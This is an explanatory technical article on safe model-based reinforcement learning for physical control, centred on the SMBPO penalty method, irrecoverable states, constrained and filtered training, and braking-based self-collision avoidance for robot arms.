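# Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Physical Safety: Robot Collisions, Wrong-Side Driving and Blood Glucose

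## Learned models, safety violations and the harms engineers name

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that scored well. Errors are harmless in a video game, but on a robot, in a car or in a patient they can break things and hurt people, so researchers have looked for ways to train by trial and error while avoiding the worst errors. One way is model-based reinforcement learning, in which the controller also learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses the predictions to improve. The predictions reveal some mistakes before the controller makes them in the real world. How much protection this gives depends a good deal on the kind of harm.

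Engineers can often list the worst outcomes before training starts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) gave three examples: a robot colliding rapidly with itself or with things around it, a car on the wrong side of the road, and a spike in a patient's blood glucose. They used these examples to argue for learned models. The examples support that argument, but they have less in common than listing them together suggests.

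A collision is a sudden physical event, and sensors can measure most of what determines it, namely the positions and speeds of the arm and the object. Wrong-side driving is a breach of a rule that can happen on an empty road without any contact, and the rule differs between countries such as France and Britain. Predicting where the car will be is the easier part of preventing it. The controller also needs to know which side the law assigns to the car, and data about how cars move do not contain that. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, gives the lane as an example of a set of safe states for a self-driving car, but somebody still has to tell the car where the lane is.

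Glucose rises slowly after a meal, and a sensor can measure it, but not how much of the meal the gut has yet to absorb or how strongly the body is responding to insulin that day. Brunke and colleagues assume throughout their review that the controller can measure the state directly, perhaps with noise. That is reasonable for a drone, but it leaves out much of the difficulty of controlling a patient's glucose. Engineers sometimes set a limit on something easier to check than the outcome. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives a cap on each dose as its medical example of a limit that must hold at every moment. A controller can obey a dose cap without predicting anything, but a cap on insulin does not prevent high glucose, and a tight one could contribute to it.

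### An arm and a cup

A robot arm has to reach past a cup and press a button. Fifty times a second, its controller reads the *state*, s, which consists of the joint angles, the joint speeds and the position of the cup. The *action*, a, is the set of torques it then sends to the motors. A new state follows, along with a *reward*, r, a number that might grow as the hand nears the button. The *policy*, π, is the rule that picks an action based on what the controller observes. The states, actions, rewards and rules of motion together form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the odds of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. This is roughly true for the arm, but false for a patient whose "state" is one glucose reading.

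The usual aim is to find the policy with the largest expected total of discounted reward:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred steps from now (two seconds, for this arm) counts for 0.37 of a point now. At γ = 0.9 it counts for almost nothing. Penalties are discounted in the same way, so a low discount factor can make a controller give almost no weight to an accident a few seconds away. The *value* of a state is the expected discounted total of rewards from there on under the controller's policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the same total with the first action fixed as a. Given good Q-values, the controller can choose well by taking the action with the highest one.

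This measure does not account for the cup. If the quickest route to the button goes through the cup, the policy that scores best will knock it over every time.

### Learning with and without a model

A *model-free* method improves its policy or Q-values directly from experience, without learning to predict the next state. If the engineer now adds a penalty for touching the cup, it has no effect until the arm hits the cup. The arm will probably have to hit it several times, from several directions, before the method learns to avoid the actions that lead to a collision. Thomas and colleagues' main complaint is that model-free algorithms typically cannot use what the engineer knew from the start, that hitting things is bad, until they have caused some of the damage.

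A *model-based* method fits a *learned model* to the same experience, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. Running the policy inside the model gives a *rollout*, a sequence of predicted states. The engineer supplies a test for whether a state is acceptable. For the arm, the test checks whether the hand overlaps the cup. From a thousand harmless reaches through empty air, the model can learn how torques move the hand. A rollout may then carry the hand to where the cup stands, and the policy receives a penalty for a collision that never happened. (Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, works on this principle.) The model only has to be accurate up to the moment of contact, so it need not predict how the cup falls or where the coffee goes.

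A controller that plans with a learned model might avoid an accident it has never had if two conditions hold. The model must be accurate in the states leading up to the accident, which a careful controller has seldom visited, and the engineer's test for the accident must work on the model's predictions. Collisions meet both conditions fairly well. In wrong-side driving, the car's motion is easy to predict, but the test fails unless the predicted state includes something like a map. For blood glucose, the test only checks whether a number is above a threshold, and nearly all the difficulty is in predicting that number.

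Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that model-based methods usually learn more efficiently than model-free ones, although accurate models are hard to build. Needing fewer real trials is a second advantage because it leaves fewer chances for an accident, whether or not the controller predicts accidents.

### Too late to brake

A *safety violation* is a state that the engineer has declared unacceptable. To avoid violations, an agent must also avoid states that are not violations themselves but from which every possible sequence of actions leads to one. Thomas and colleagues call these states *irrecoverable*, and give the example of a car that has not yet touched a pedestrian but is too close and too fast to stop. The arm has such states too. If the hand moves straight at the cup at one metre per second, and the motors can slow it by at most five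 metres per second squared, it needs ten centimetres and a fifth of a second to stop. If it is still moving at that speed six centimetres from the cup, it will hit the cup unless it can swerve.

The engineer can usually list the violations but not the irrecoverable states, because identifying those states requires knowing how the system moves, which the controller is still learning.

The idea predates the use of deep learning in robotics. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) encountered it at Siemens while working on gas turbines. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, they called states from which a fatal step is unavoidable "supercritical". Their simulated turbine earns more reward at higher power, but high power also increases a humming in the combustion chamber that can damage the machine. Any reward below −1 counts as fatal. A state can earn a high reward and still be supercritical.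 At 95% fuel and a humming level of 3, the turbine earns about 3.3, close to the maximum of 3.6. Even if the controller then cuts fuel as fast as the rules allow, the reward falls to 2.2, then −0.4, then −5.9, and no other choice of actions avoids a fatal step.

So the *horizon*, the number of steps the controller predicts ahead, has to reach from the point of no return to the accident. At that speed, an arm that predicts three steps ahead covers only six centimetres and detects the collision too late. Ten steps are enough because the arm can stop in that time. Thomas and colleagues base their argument on the assumption that a short horizon is enough in practice, which is convincing for braking but less obviously true of digestion. Insulin takes time to act, so a large meal can make a spike inevitable well before the sensor shows it.

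A longer horizon is hard to use because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so errors build on earlier errors. This is called *compounding error*. Suppose the model adds one millimetre of error at each step, and each step also enlarges the existing error by a fifth. After ten steps, the hand's predicted position is off by 26 millimetres, which may be enough to make the hand hit the cup instead of passing it. After thirty steps, it is off by more than a metre. Errors in real models need not grow at this rate, but they also compound, and the problem worsens when the predicted states become unlike anything in the training data.

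*Model uncertainty* is an estimate of how unreliable a model's prediction is. A common way to get this estimate is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and often differ elsewhere, so a controller can treat disagreement as a warning. This warning can fail to appear when it is needed, because models trained on the same data can all make the same wrong prediction.

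### The reward, a constraint or a filter

The simplest way to account for safety is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, but it is hard to choose the size of the penalty. Suppose the short route past the cup earns five points more than the detour before penalties and hits the cup one time in five. Any penalty below 25 then leaves the short route optimal. Nobody knows those figures before training. Kushwaha and colleagues say that penalty weights in general need tuning and do not guarantee that the safety limit holds.

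The second option is to state the limit itself. A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps safety cost apart from reward and gives it a budget. Let the cost c be 1 when the arm touches the cup and 0 otherwise, and write J_c(π) for the expected total. The problem becomes:

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

With d = 0.01, and leaving discounting aside, the arm may hit the cup once in a hundred reaches. The standard way to solve this uses a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which acts as a price on safety cost. The controller maximises r − λc, as if λ were an ordinary penalty, and after each round of training the algorithm adjusts the price, never letting it go below zero:

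λ ← λ + α( J_c(π) − d )

The engineer chooses a tolerable accident rate, which people can at least debate, and the algorithm uses the data to set the penalty for accidents. The penalty rises while the accident rate is above that limit and falls while it is below. The step size α sets how fast the penalty changes.

The cup example also shows how training can become unstable. Suppose α is 50 and the controller finds the best policy for the current multiplier in every round. On the short route, the multiplier rises by 9.5 a round until it passes 25. The arm then switches to the detour, collisions stop, and the multiplier falls by 0.5 a round. Once it drops below 25, the short route becomes the best choice again and the arm goes back to hitting cups. In the long run, the arm spends one round in twenty on the short route and averages exactly one collision per hundred reaches. This meets the budget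 on average, but the policy never settles. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of instability in training as a widely recognised problem, even for methods that use a single multiplier.

A more basic objection is that a budget on expected cost allows some accidents by design. A rate of one in a hundred is acceptable for spilling coffee but not for hitting pedestrians. Brunke and colleagues sort methods by whether they encourage safety, achieve it with a stated probability, or guarantee it, and they place both penalties and expected-cost budgets at the lowest level. The algorithm also raises the penalty weight only after the cost has been too high, so unless it estimates that cost from model rollouts, it has to learn from real accidents.

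*Safe exploration* means keeping violations rare or absent while the controller is still learning. One way to do this is the third option, a *safety filter*, which checks each action just before it reaches the motors and changes or blocks any it predicts to be unsafe. Ordinary exploration tries random actions, some of which may be fatal. In 2008, Hans and colleagues added the main parts of such a filter, a function that estimates the worst reward to follow an action and a *fallback policy* (they say "backup") that steers the plant back to known states. In two simulated runs that started from a safe state, the controller avoided every fatal step and still gathered enough data to train policies that matched the optimum or came within 3% of it. One of the two fallback policies was itself learned, from only 324 recorded steps. It was less safe than it could have been, so the controller rejected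 actions sooner than necessary and explored less.

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues put safe exploration on the wider AI safety agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They observed that engineers often get by with a hard-coded override, such as a helicopter that climbs when it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but they doubted that it would scale to running a power grid. For more complex cases, they suggested using a model to check whether an action leaves the region known to be safe, or allowing only actions from which a trusted policy could recover. The three harms that Thomas and colleagues list are among the easier cases, because they have already been identified.

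Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a filter need not limit how well a controller eventually performs, as engineers had long suspected it would. If training starts in a safe state, and the filter steps in only when an action would leave the largest set of states from which safety can be maintained, the controller can eventually perform as well as the best safe policy. Building such a filter requires knowing where the irrecoverable states begin, which is what the engineer could not write down in the first place. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains its filter with a learned approximation of the dynamics, which reintroduces the learned model's errors. A filter can also hide what a controller has failed to learn. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a controller trained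 with a filter may come to depend on it and do badly without it, in which case the filter has to stay on after training ends.

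## Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization: penalising accidents the model foresees

Thomas and colleagues presented Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO) at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. The algorithm penalises the policy for accidents that happen only in the learned model's rollouts. Penalising accidents was already common, but Thomas and colleagues added a formula for how large the penalty must be and a proof that, under certain assumptions, the best policy with a penalty that large never causes an accident.

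### A car and a pedestrian

In the paper's example, a car is heading towards a pedestrian standing in the road, and its controller can accelerate, brake or do neither. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 2.5 seconds and 18.75 metres to stop. If it brakes fully from 20 metres away, it stops 1.25 metres short of the pedestrian. From 18 metres, it hits the pedestrian two seconds later, still moving at 3 metres per second. The state at 18 metres is therefore irrecoverable, even though the collision has not happened yet.

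A controller that acts ten times a second gets 25 actions in those 2.5 seconds. If the car is in an irrecoverable state at this speed, it will crash within 25 steps whatever the controller does, because full braking would stop it in 25 steps and gentler braking would only make it crash sooner. Thomas and colleagues turn this into their central assumption, which is that there is a number H* such that, from any irrecoverable state, every possible sequence of actions leads to a violation within H* steps. H* has to cover the worst case, so if the same car can reach 30 metres per second, where it needs 5 seconds and 75 metres to stop, H* is 50.

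The assumption only requires that some H* exists, but the method also needs H* to be small, because both the penalty and the number of steps the model has to predict grow with it. A drone that has flown too far to get home on its battery may stay in the air for several minutes before it comes down, so at ten actions a second its H* is in the thousands.

### The size of the penalty

For the proof, an accident is permanent. A car that has hit the pedestrian stays in that state for ever and receives a reward of −C at every step. How large must C be for every safe action to have a higher Q-value than every unsafe one? (An unsafe action is one that leads to a violation or to an irrecoverable state.)

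After an unsafe action, the controller can collect the highest reward, r_max, for at most H* steps before the penalties start. Its discounted total is therefore at most

r_max(1 − γ^H*)/(1 − γ) − Cγ^H*/(1 − γ)

After a safe action, the controller can still avoid accidents for ever. Even if it gets the lowest reward, r_min, at every step, its total is

r_min/(1 − γ)

The penalty is large enough if the first total is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

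C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

The table gives the smallest penalty for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the value Thomas and colleagues used in their experiments. The last column gives C/(1 − γ), the single penalty at the moment of the crash that is equivalent to the endless series of penalties.

| H* (steps) | C must exceed | As a single payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
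| 25 | 0.29 | 29 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,120 |

A penalty of 0.11 can offset rewards of up to 1 per step because the controller receives it at every step forever after a crash. Discounted back to the moment of the unsafe action, the penalties total about 9.6, which exactly cancels what the controller could have earned in the ten steps before the crash.

Because γ^H* shrinks exponentially as H* grows, the penalty becomes very large at long horizons. At H* = 500, the Q-values range from 100 for a perfect drive to about −15,000 for a crash, and a neural network fitting both may distinguish poorly between good and mediocre drives. The penalty also depends on how often the controller acts. At fifty actions a second, the car's 2.5 seconds become 125 steps, and the smallest penalty rises from 0.29 to 2.5 for the same car and road at the same discount factor.

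In the example of the arm and the cup, the right penalty depended on how much the short route gained and how often it hit the cup. The formula can be used without knowing the gain because it is based on the worst case for rewards, which makes the penalty larger than most tasks require. How often the arm hits the cup isn't required either, because the formula is derived for a deterministic world, where an unsafe action always ends in an accident.

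### When the model may be wrong

So far the result applies only to a controller with the true Q-values, which can't be computed without knowing exactly how the car moves. To allow for an imperfect model, Thomas and colleagues let the model predict a set of possible next states instead of one. They call the model *calibrated* if the set contains the true next state for every state and action.

Ordinary Q-learning updates a Q-value by adding the reward to the discounted value of the best action in the next state. With a set of possible next states, the controller can take the worst of them. Thomas and colleagues name this update the "Bellmin" operator, after the usual Bellman operator:

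Q(s, a) ← r̃(s, a) + γ min_{s′ ∈ T̂(s, a)} max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)

Here r̃ is the reward with the penalty included, and T̂(s, a) is the set of predicted next states. Each application of the operator shrinks the largest gap between any two candidate Q-functions to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to a single Q-function. These pessimistic Q-values are never higher than the true ones, because the true next state is in the set and the update takes the minimum over that set.

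Under the main theorem (Theorem 3.1), the action with the highest pessimistic Q-value in a state is safe if at least one action there has a pessimistic Q-value of r_min/(1 − γ) or more. The penalty formula puts the true Q-value of every unsafe action below this threshold, and the pessimistic Q-value is no higher than the true one, so any action that reaches the threshold is safe. With rewards between 0 and 1 the threshold is zero, so the car should look for an action whose pessimistic Q-value is not negative.

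Suppose the model knows the car's speed exactly but may be wrong about its position by up to 10 centimetres at each step while the car is moving. A pessimistic controller must treat every error as moving the car towards the pedestrian. Over 25 steps of braking, these errors add up to 2.5 metres, so the condition for braking holds from 21.25 metres instead of 18.75. The controller brakes earlier than necessary, which is acceptable here. With an error of a metre at each step, it would need almost 44 metres, and in a busy town it might find no action that qualifies.

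In that case the theorem gives no assurance. Thomas and colleagues expect this to happen far from the data, where the set of predicted states must be large to be sure of containing the true one. They think the condition plausibly holds in states the controller has already visited, but that would leave out many of the states a learning controller is about to enter. Calibration is also a strong requirement, since it has to hold even for states nobody has observed.

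### From the proof to the program

SMBPO builds on Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which Michael Janner and colleagues published in 2019 without a particular focus on safety. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the design to Richard Sutton's 1990 work, in which a controller also learned from both real and imagined steps. In MBPO, the task may last a thousand steps, but each imagined rollout covers only a few. According to the survey, using rollouts much shorter than the task keeps the harm from model errors manageable.

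The program works as follows.

1. It takes random actions for a while and stores the results.
2. It runs the current policy for one episode and adds the new steps to the store.
3. It refits several neural networks, together called an ensemble, to everything in the store. Each network predicts the next state and the reward as a bell curve, with a mean and a spread.
4. It looks up the highest and lowest rewards seen so far and recalculates C from the formula.
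5. It picks real states from the store and runs the policy forward ten steps from each, choosing one of the networks at random to make each prediction.
6. It updates the Q-values and the policy on a mixture of one-tenth real steps and nine-tenths imagined ones, and then returns to the second step.

The last step uses *soft actor-critic*, a common model-free algorithm. One network, the critic, estimates Q-values, and training shifts another, the actor, towards actions with high estimates. The training objective also includes a bonus for keeping the actor's choices somewhat random, which helps it explore. When a predicted state is in the engineer's unsafe set, the program assigns it the value −C/(1 − γ) directly, without simulating what follows.

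Thomas and colleagues say that the rollout length H should ideally exceed H*, which nobody knows in advance, but that longer rollouts give errors more chance to compound. They tried 5 and 10 steps and kept 10, which worked slightly better. Ten steps would be short for the car. At a constant 15 metres per second, it covers 15 metres in ten steps, so a rollout that starts 18 metres from the pedestrian, too close to avoid a crash, can end before the crash happens. The critic may make up for this, because a rollout that starts at 12 metres includes the crash and lowers the Q-values there, and further updates carry the low values back to states farther away. But rollouts start from real states, and a careful driver's data contains few states 12 metres from a pedestrian at full speed.

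SMBPO also uses the model only during training. Once the policy is running, it picks each action directly from what it observes. An alternative is *model predictive control*, which plans several steps ahead with the model, carries out the first action and plans again. Thomas and colleagues rejected it because it may need too much computation for a robot that has to react in real time, and because it maximises reward only within its short horizon, which can lead to poor results on tasks that need longer planning. SMBPO avoids both problems, because the trained policy is quick to run and the critic estimates rewards beyond the ten steps. The drawback is that no rollout checks the policy's actions, even in situations unlike those it trained on.

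### Four simulated robots

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: a one-legged hopper, a flat two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. All four were rewarded for moving forwards, minus a small penalty for effort. An episode ended at any safety violation, which meant the half-cheetah touching the ground with its head or one of the other robots falling over. These benchmarks normally give three of the robots a constant bonus for each step they stay upright, but the experimenters removed it so that the reward would not already encourage safety.

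The experimenters compared SMBPO with six alternatives. One was plain MBPO, which is SMBPO with C set to zero, and another was MBPO with the bonus for staying upright restored. The other four were model-free methods that learn to estimate the risk of an accident, including Recovery RL, which hands control to a separate recovery policy when the estimated risk is high. They ran each algorithm with five random seeds and plotted each policy's reward against the violations accumulated during training.

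SMBPO performed as well as the model-free methods or better, with a fraction of their violations. Plain MBPO learned about as fast as SMBPO but caused more accidents. The comparison with MBPO is more informative because the two programs use the same kind of model and differ only in the penalty. SMBPO may have had fewer violations than the model-free methods because it predicted accidents, because it needed less practice, or both.

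In a further test, the experimenters set the penalty C by hand. Larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower progress, so the choice of C still matters in practice. The formula guarantees only that the best policy is safe, and in these experiments the controller was still working towards that policy during training.

The experiments test falling rather than the three harms that motivated the paper: robots hitting objects or themselves, cars driving on the wrong side of the road, and unsafe blood glucose. Falling suits the method unusually well because a program can recognise it from the position of the body, and a robot that has lost its balance soon hits the ground, so H* is small. Thomas and colleagues also removed contact forces from the ant's and humanoid's observations because those forces are hard to model. Removing them matters little for staying upright, but a robot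 that works near people may need to predict how hard it will press.

The missing comparison is with a model-free method that uses the same penalty. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) describes such a method. It uses the same formula for C and the same assumption about H*, sets H* to 10, and combines the penalty with a learned estimate of risk that reduces the reward for dangerous actions. One of the baselines was soft actor-critic with only the penalty. On seven simulated tasks, including a drone that had to stay inside a boundary and a robot hand that could crush an egg, the full method had considerably fewer failures than earlier model-free methods, with similar or higher rewards. The penalty therefore does not need a learned model. A model makes it possible to apply the penalty before a real accident,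 but the paper did not measure how much this helps because it did not include SMBPO in the comparison.

*ROSARL* (2023) instead estimates the penalty it needs during training. Its model-free learner keeps updating the estimate and applies it whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, such as lava in one of the tests. The engineer does not have to guess the right penalty, but the agent still has to enter the lava to receive it.

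### Where the program leaves the proof

SMBPO starts by acting at random to gather data for its first model. It is likely to cause some violations during this stage, so it is open to the same criticism as model-free methods. A simulated hopper can fall over many times without harm, but a real car cannot safely start this way.

Some prior knowledge seems unavoidable. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about how the system behaves. Their algorithm needs a rough model with a known error limit, and at least one policy that is safe under every version of the system within that limit. SMBPO starts with only the engineer's list of unsafe states, so it can recognise an accident but has no known safe policy to start from.

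The theorem relies on the worst of the next states that the ensemble predicts, but the program trains the critic on the average over the ensemble's models. Thomas and colleagues report that the average worked better, probably because using the worst prediction was too cautious and held back exploration.

It also changes which risks the controller will accept. Suppose four of the ensemble's five networks predict that overtaking leads to a safe state worth 50, and the fifth predicts a crash. With H* at 10, the crash is worth about −11. The average is about 38, so the controller prefers overtaking if staying in lane is worth 35. Under the Bellmin operator, overtaking is worth −11, so the controller stays in lane. The formula gives the smallest penalty that outweighs the rewards before a *certain* crash. If the critic averages over the five models, it treats the crash as having a one-in-five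 chance, and a penalty of that size may no longer be enough.

Vignola and colleagues tested almost exactly this difference, although their algorithm limits expected safety cost instead of adding a penalty. It draws many plausible models of the system and requires the policy to stay within the limit in every one. A second version applied the limit only to the average model. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the full algorithm stayed within the limit throughout training, while the version with the average model exceeded it on both. They then ran a small remote-controlled race car around an obstacle made of tyres, starting from a policy trained on recorded drives. The full algorithm stayed safe and improved on the starting policy, while the version that relied on an average estimate lost more energy in collisions during training. These were only three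 runs on one car, but they agree with the simulations and suggest that SMBPO lost a good deal of protection when it switched to the average.

The theorem also covers only a policy that always takes the action with the highest pessimistic value. Soft actor-critic is designed to keep some randomness in its choices, so during training it can pick a dangerous action even when that action's Q-value is correctly low.

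The assumption of a deterministic world is harder to remove. A pedestrian may step off the kerb or stay on it, and the car's controls do not decide which. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline a version for uncertain outcomes, which they did not test. An action counts as irrecoverable at level p if even the best driving afterwards leaves a probability of at least p of an accident at some point. The new assumption is that any such action leads to an accident within H steps with probability at least q. Part of the condition on the penalty then becomes

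C > ( r_max(1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p)r_min ) / ( qγ^H − p )

The same appendix states that q cannot exceed p. If so, the denominator is negative, the rearrangement fails, and with rewards between 0 and 1, no penalty can satisfy the original requirement. With p at 10%, an action with a 9.9% chance of an accident counts as safe and one with a 10% chance does not, and no penalty can reliably separate risks that close together. The formula works if there is a wide gap between safe and dangerous actions, because q can then exceed p, contrary to the appendix. Suppose every action has either less than a 5% chance of ever leading to an accident or at least a 50% chance of causing one within ten steps. Then C must exceed about 1.4, thirteen times the figure for a deterministic world. A robot's risk of losing its balance may follow this pattern, but traffic has many risks between those two levels.

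The last requirement is a test, written by an engineer, that detects accidents in the model's predictions. In the car example, the predicted state must include the pedestrian's position, because a model that predicts only the car's own motion will never predict a collision. The test would have to cover people, cyclists and parked cars, some of which move independently of the car.

### Crashing in a simulator

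The claim that model-free methods must have accidents before they learn to avoid them holds for training in the real world, but much model-free training happens in simulation. An engineer can let a simulated robot crash a million times, then install the finished policy on the real machine. The simulator serves the same purpose as SMBPO's learned model, except that engineers wrote it from the laws of physics instead of fitting it to data.

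Training in a simulator is ordinary practice. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) list "a simulator or the system" as the sources of a model-free method's experience, and they credit simulated data and massively parallel computing with extending deep reinforcement learning to harder control problems. Thomas and colleagues ran their own experiments in a simulator, MuJoCo, and the falls they counted stood in for accidents on real hardware. SMBPO on a real machine would start with random actions, so the easiest way to avoid falls when teaching one of those four robots to walk in a laboratory would be to finish as much of the training as possible in MuJoCo.

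The objection is weaker where the simulator is wrong. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, but the real road is wet and the car manages only 4, so it needs 28 metres to stop. If the policy has learned to brake at the last moment that was safe in simulation, 18.75 metres from the pedestrian, the car hits them at almost 9 metres per second. A model fitted to data from the wet road would include the weaker braking, provided the car had braked there before. Engineers can also train the policy on many simulated roads with different grip, which makes it more cautious on all of them, but they have to think of the right variations beforehand.

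Vignola and colleagues similarly argue that reinforcement learning is largely confined to systems that engineers can simulate accurately or for which they have good demonstrations, because it needs many trials and each one is dangerous. A learned model is therefore most useful where no adequate simulator exists, or where the individual machine or patient differs from the simulated one. This claim is narrower than the one Thomas and colleagues made, but still substantial.

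The two approaches also combine well. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy, which can come from a simulator with a known limit on its error or from recorded data, and uses a learned model to improve on it during real operation. The controller tries out risky behaviour only inside the model. In the real world it returns to the cautious policy whenever the safety cost so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come, would exceed the budget. When the cautious policy comes from a simulator, the accidents it first learns from happen there, and the learned model corrects for the simulator's errors.

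### The method since 2021

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 mostly treat SMBPO as one of a group of practical methods without firm guarantees. Wendl and colleagues list it among eleven papers that scale to complex tasks but vary in their theoretical guarantees and in how well they prevent accidents during learning. In their survey, Schoellig and colleagues say that model-free reinforcement learning has no built-in guarantee. For model-based methods, they name four sources of safety: Lyapunov functions and barrier functions (two mathematical tools for proving that a system stays within bounds), safety filters, and budgets on expected cost. They present these as examples and do not include a penalty like SMBPO's among them.

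Penalties are still used for comparison. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes two baselines that train ordinary soft actor-critic with a fixed amount subtracted from the reward for each step that ends outside the safe set, 1 in one baseline and 1,000 in the other. Neither figure comes from a formula like the one in SMBPO. The wide gap between them suggests that choosing a penalty is still largely guesswork without a value for H*.

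*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* is closer to SMBPO. Its controller also learns about failures from imagined rollouts, but it avoids states where the models disagree, just as it avoids failures. This restores some of the caution that SMBPO lost by averaging. On a cart carrying a balanced pole to a goal, and on a simulated two-legged walker, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than the methods it was compared with, and at most one per run on the cart. SMBPO was not among them, so the size of the improvement over it is unknown. The algorithm also starts from recorded data, so someone or something has to operate the system first. On the walker, the region in which the controller relied on its model grew only slowly, and the controller's performance levelled off.

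Caution still reduces performance in newer systems. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) compared several methods on simulated navigation tasks. SafeDreamer, which uses a learned world model to avoid safety violations, kept them very low but lost a lot of reward. It stopped improving on two of the harder tasks, which model-free methods eventually learned.

SMBPO's theory aims to keep the controller out of every unsafe state, and no later method yet does this satisfactorily. Vignola and colleagues prove their guarantee only for a budget on expected cost, which allows an occasional accident. They cite Thomas and colleagues for the stricter kind of safety, and leave guaranteeing it with high probability for complex systems and general policies to future work.

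## Robot arms that must not hit themselves

SMBPO has to learn how a robot moves before it can predict an accident. For collisions between a robot's own parts, engineers already have most of the model. The design files give the length and shape of every link, and sensors measure the angle of every joint, so a controller can check for self-collision without training data.

An untrained neural network sends roughly random commands to each joint of a robot. Nothing coordinates the left arm with the right, although both move in the same space in front of the chest, so they can collide. Kiemel and Kröger (2022), in *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors*, measured how often collisions occurred in a simulation of ARMAR-6, a humanoid robot with two arms. With random actions, 75% of eight-second episodes included a collision. Training without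 collision protection made the robot much better at its task, but it still collided in 64.8% of episodes.

### From joint angles to distances

Because the links are rigid, the joint angles determine where every link is. A program can represent each link as a simple shape, such as a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends). The gap between two capsules is the shortest distance between their centre lines, minus the two radii.

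Suppose a robot's shoulders are 60 cm apart. Each arm is one straight capsule with a radius of 5 cm, and its centre line is 50 cm long. If both arms swing inwards by an angle θ from straight ahead, the gap between the hands in centimetres is

d(θ) = 60 − 2 × 50 sin θ − 2 × 5 = 50 − 100 sin θ

The gap is 50 cm when the arms point straight ahead and 16 cm at 20°, and the hands touch at 30°.

A real robot has many more links, and the program has to check every pair that could collide. For ARMAR-6, with 17 joints under control, Kiemel and Kröger checked 151 pairs of links. They also simulated a version with four arms and 33 joints, which required checking 610 pairs. The shapes and joint limits come from a standard description file, so adapting the method to another robot takes little work.

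### Checking only the next pose

A moving arm can't stop at once. Suppose both arms in the example swing inwards at 1.5 radians per second, the motors can slow them by 5 radians per second squared, and the controller chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. Each arm moves 8.6° per step and needs another 12.9° to stop. The table shows what happens if the arms keep swinging.

| Time | Angle | Gap | If both arms brake fully from here |
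| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 s | 10.0° | 33 cm | they stop at 22.9°, 11 cm apart |
| 0.1 s | 18.6° | 18 cm | they collide |
| 0.2 s | 27.2° | 4 cm | they collide |

A controller that checks only the next pose accepts the moves to 18.6° and then 27.2°, because the hands are still apart in both poses. At 27.2° it finds that the next pose would cause a collision and brakes, but each hand is still moving at about 0.66 metres per second when they meet. With only these two joints to move, the arms were in an irrecoverable state from 18.6° onwards.

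Joint limits make this worse. A robot with more joints might lift one hand over the other, but not if the joint it needs is already at the end of its range. Motors also have limits on *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. If full braking takes a tenth of a second to build up, the arms travel about 4° further before they stop.

### A braking motion in reserve

At each step, Kiemel and Kröger's method executes an action only if the robot will still be able to stop safely afterwards.

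1. The neural network outputs one number between −1 and 1 for each joint. The program maps this number onto the range of accelerations that keep the joint within its limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk.
2. A physics simulator, PyBullet, runs the resulting motion for 0.1 seconds and then brakes the robot to a full stop.
3. If every gap stays above a safety distance and no motor exceeds its torque limit, the robot executes the action.
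4. Otherwise it executes the next part of the braking motion that passed the check in an earlier step.

The robot starts at rest in a safe pose and never moves without a tested way to stop, so it always has a safe alternative. In the example, the simulator rejects the step from 10° to 18.6° because braking afterwards would end in a collision. The robot instead brakes from 10°, using a motion the simulator tested before the arms reached that angle, and stops with its hands 11 cm apart.

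Kiemel and Kröger trained policies for five simulated set-ups: one, two and three industrial arms, ARMAR-6, and a four-armed version of ARMAR-6. The task was to reach as many randomly placed points as possible in eight seconds. Neither random nor trained policies caused a collision in 900 episodes per set-up. The results below are for ARMAR-6 with a separate target for each hand.

| Policy | Targets per episode | Episodes with a collision | Actions replaced |
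| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, no check | 0.07 | 75.0% | – |
| Trained and run without the check | 18.57 | 64.8% | – |
| Trained without the check, run with it | 14.86 | 0.0% | 23.0% |
| Trained and run with the check | 16.08 | 0.0% | 9.1% |

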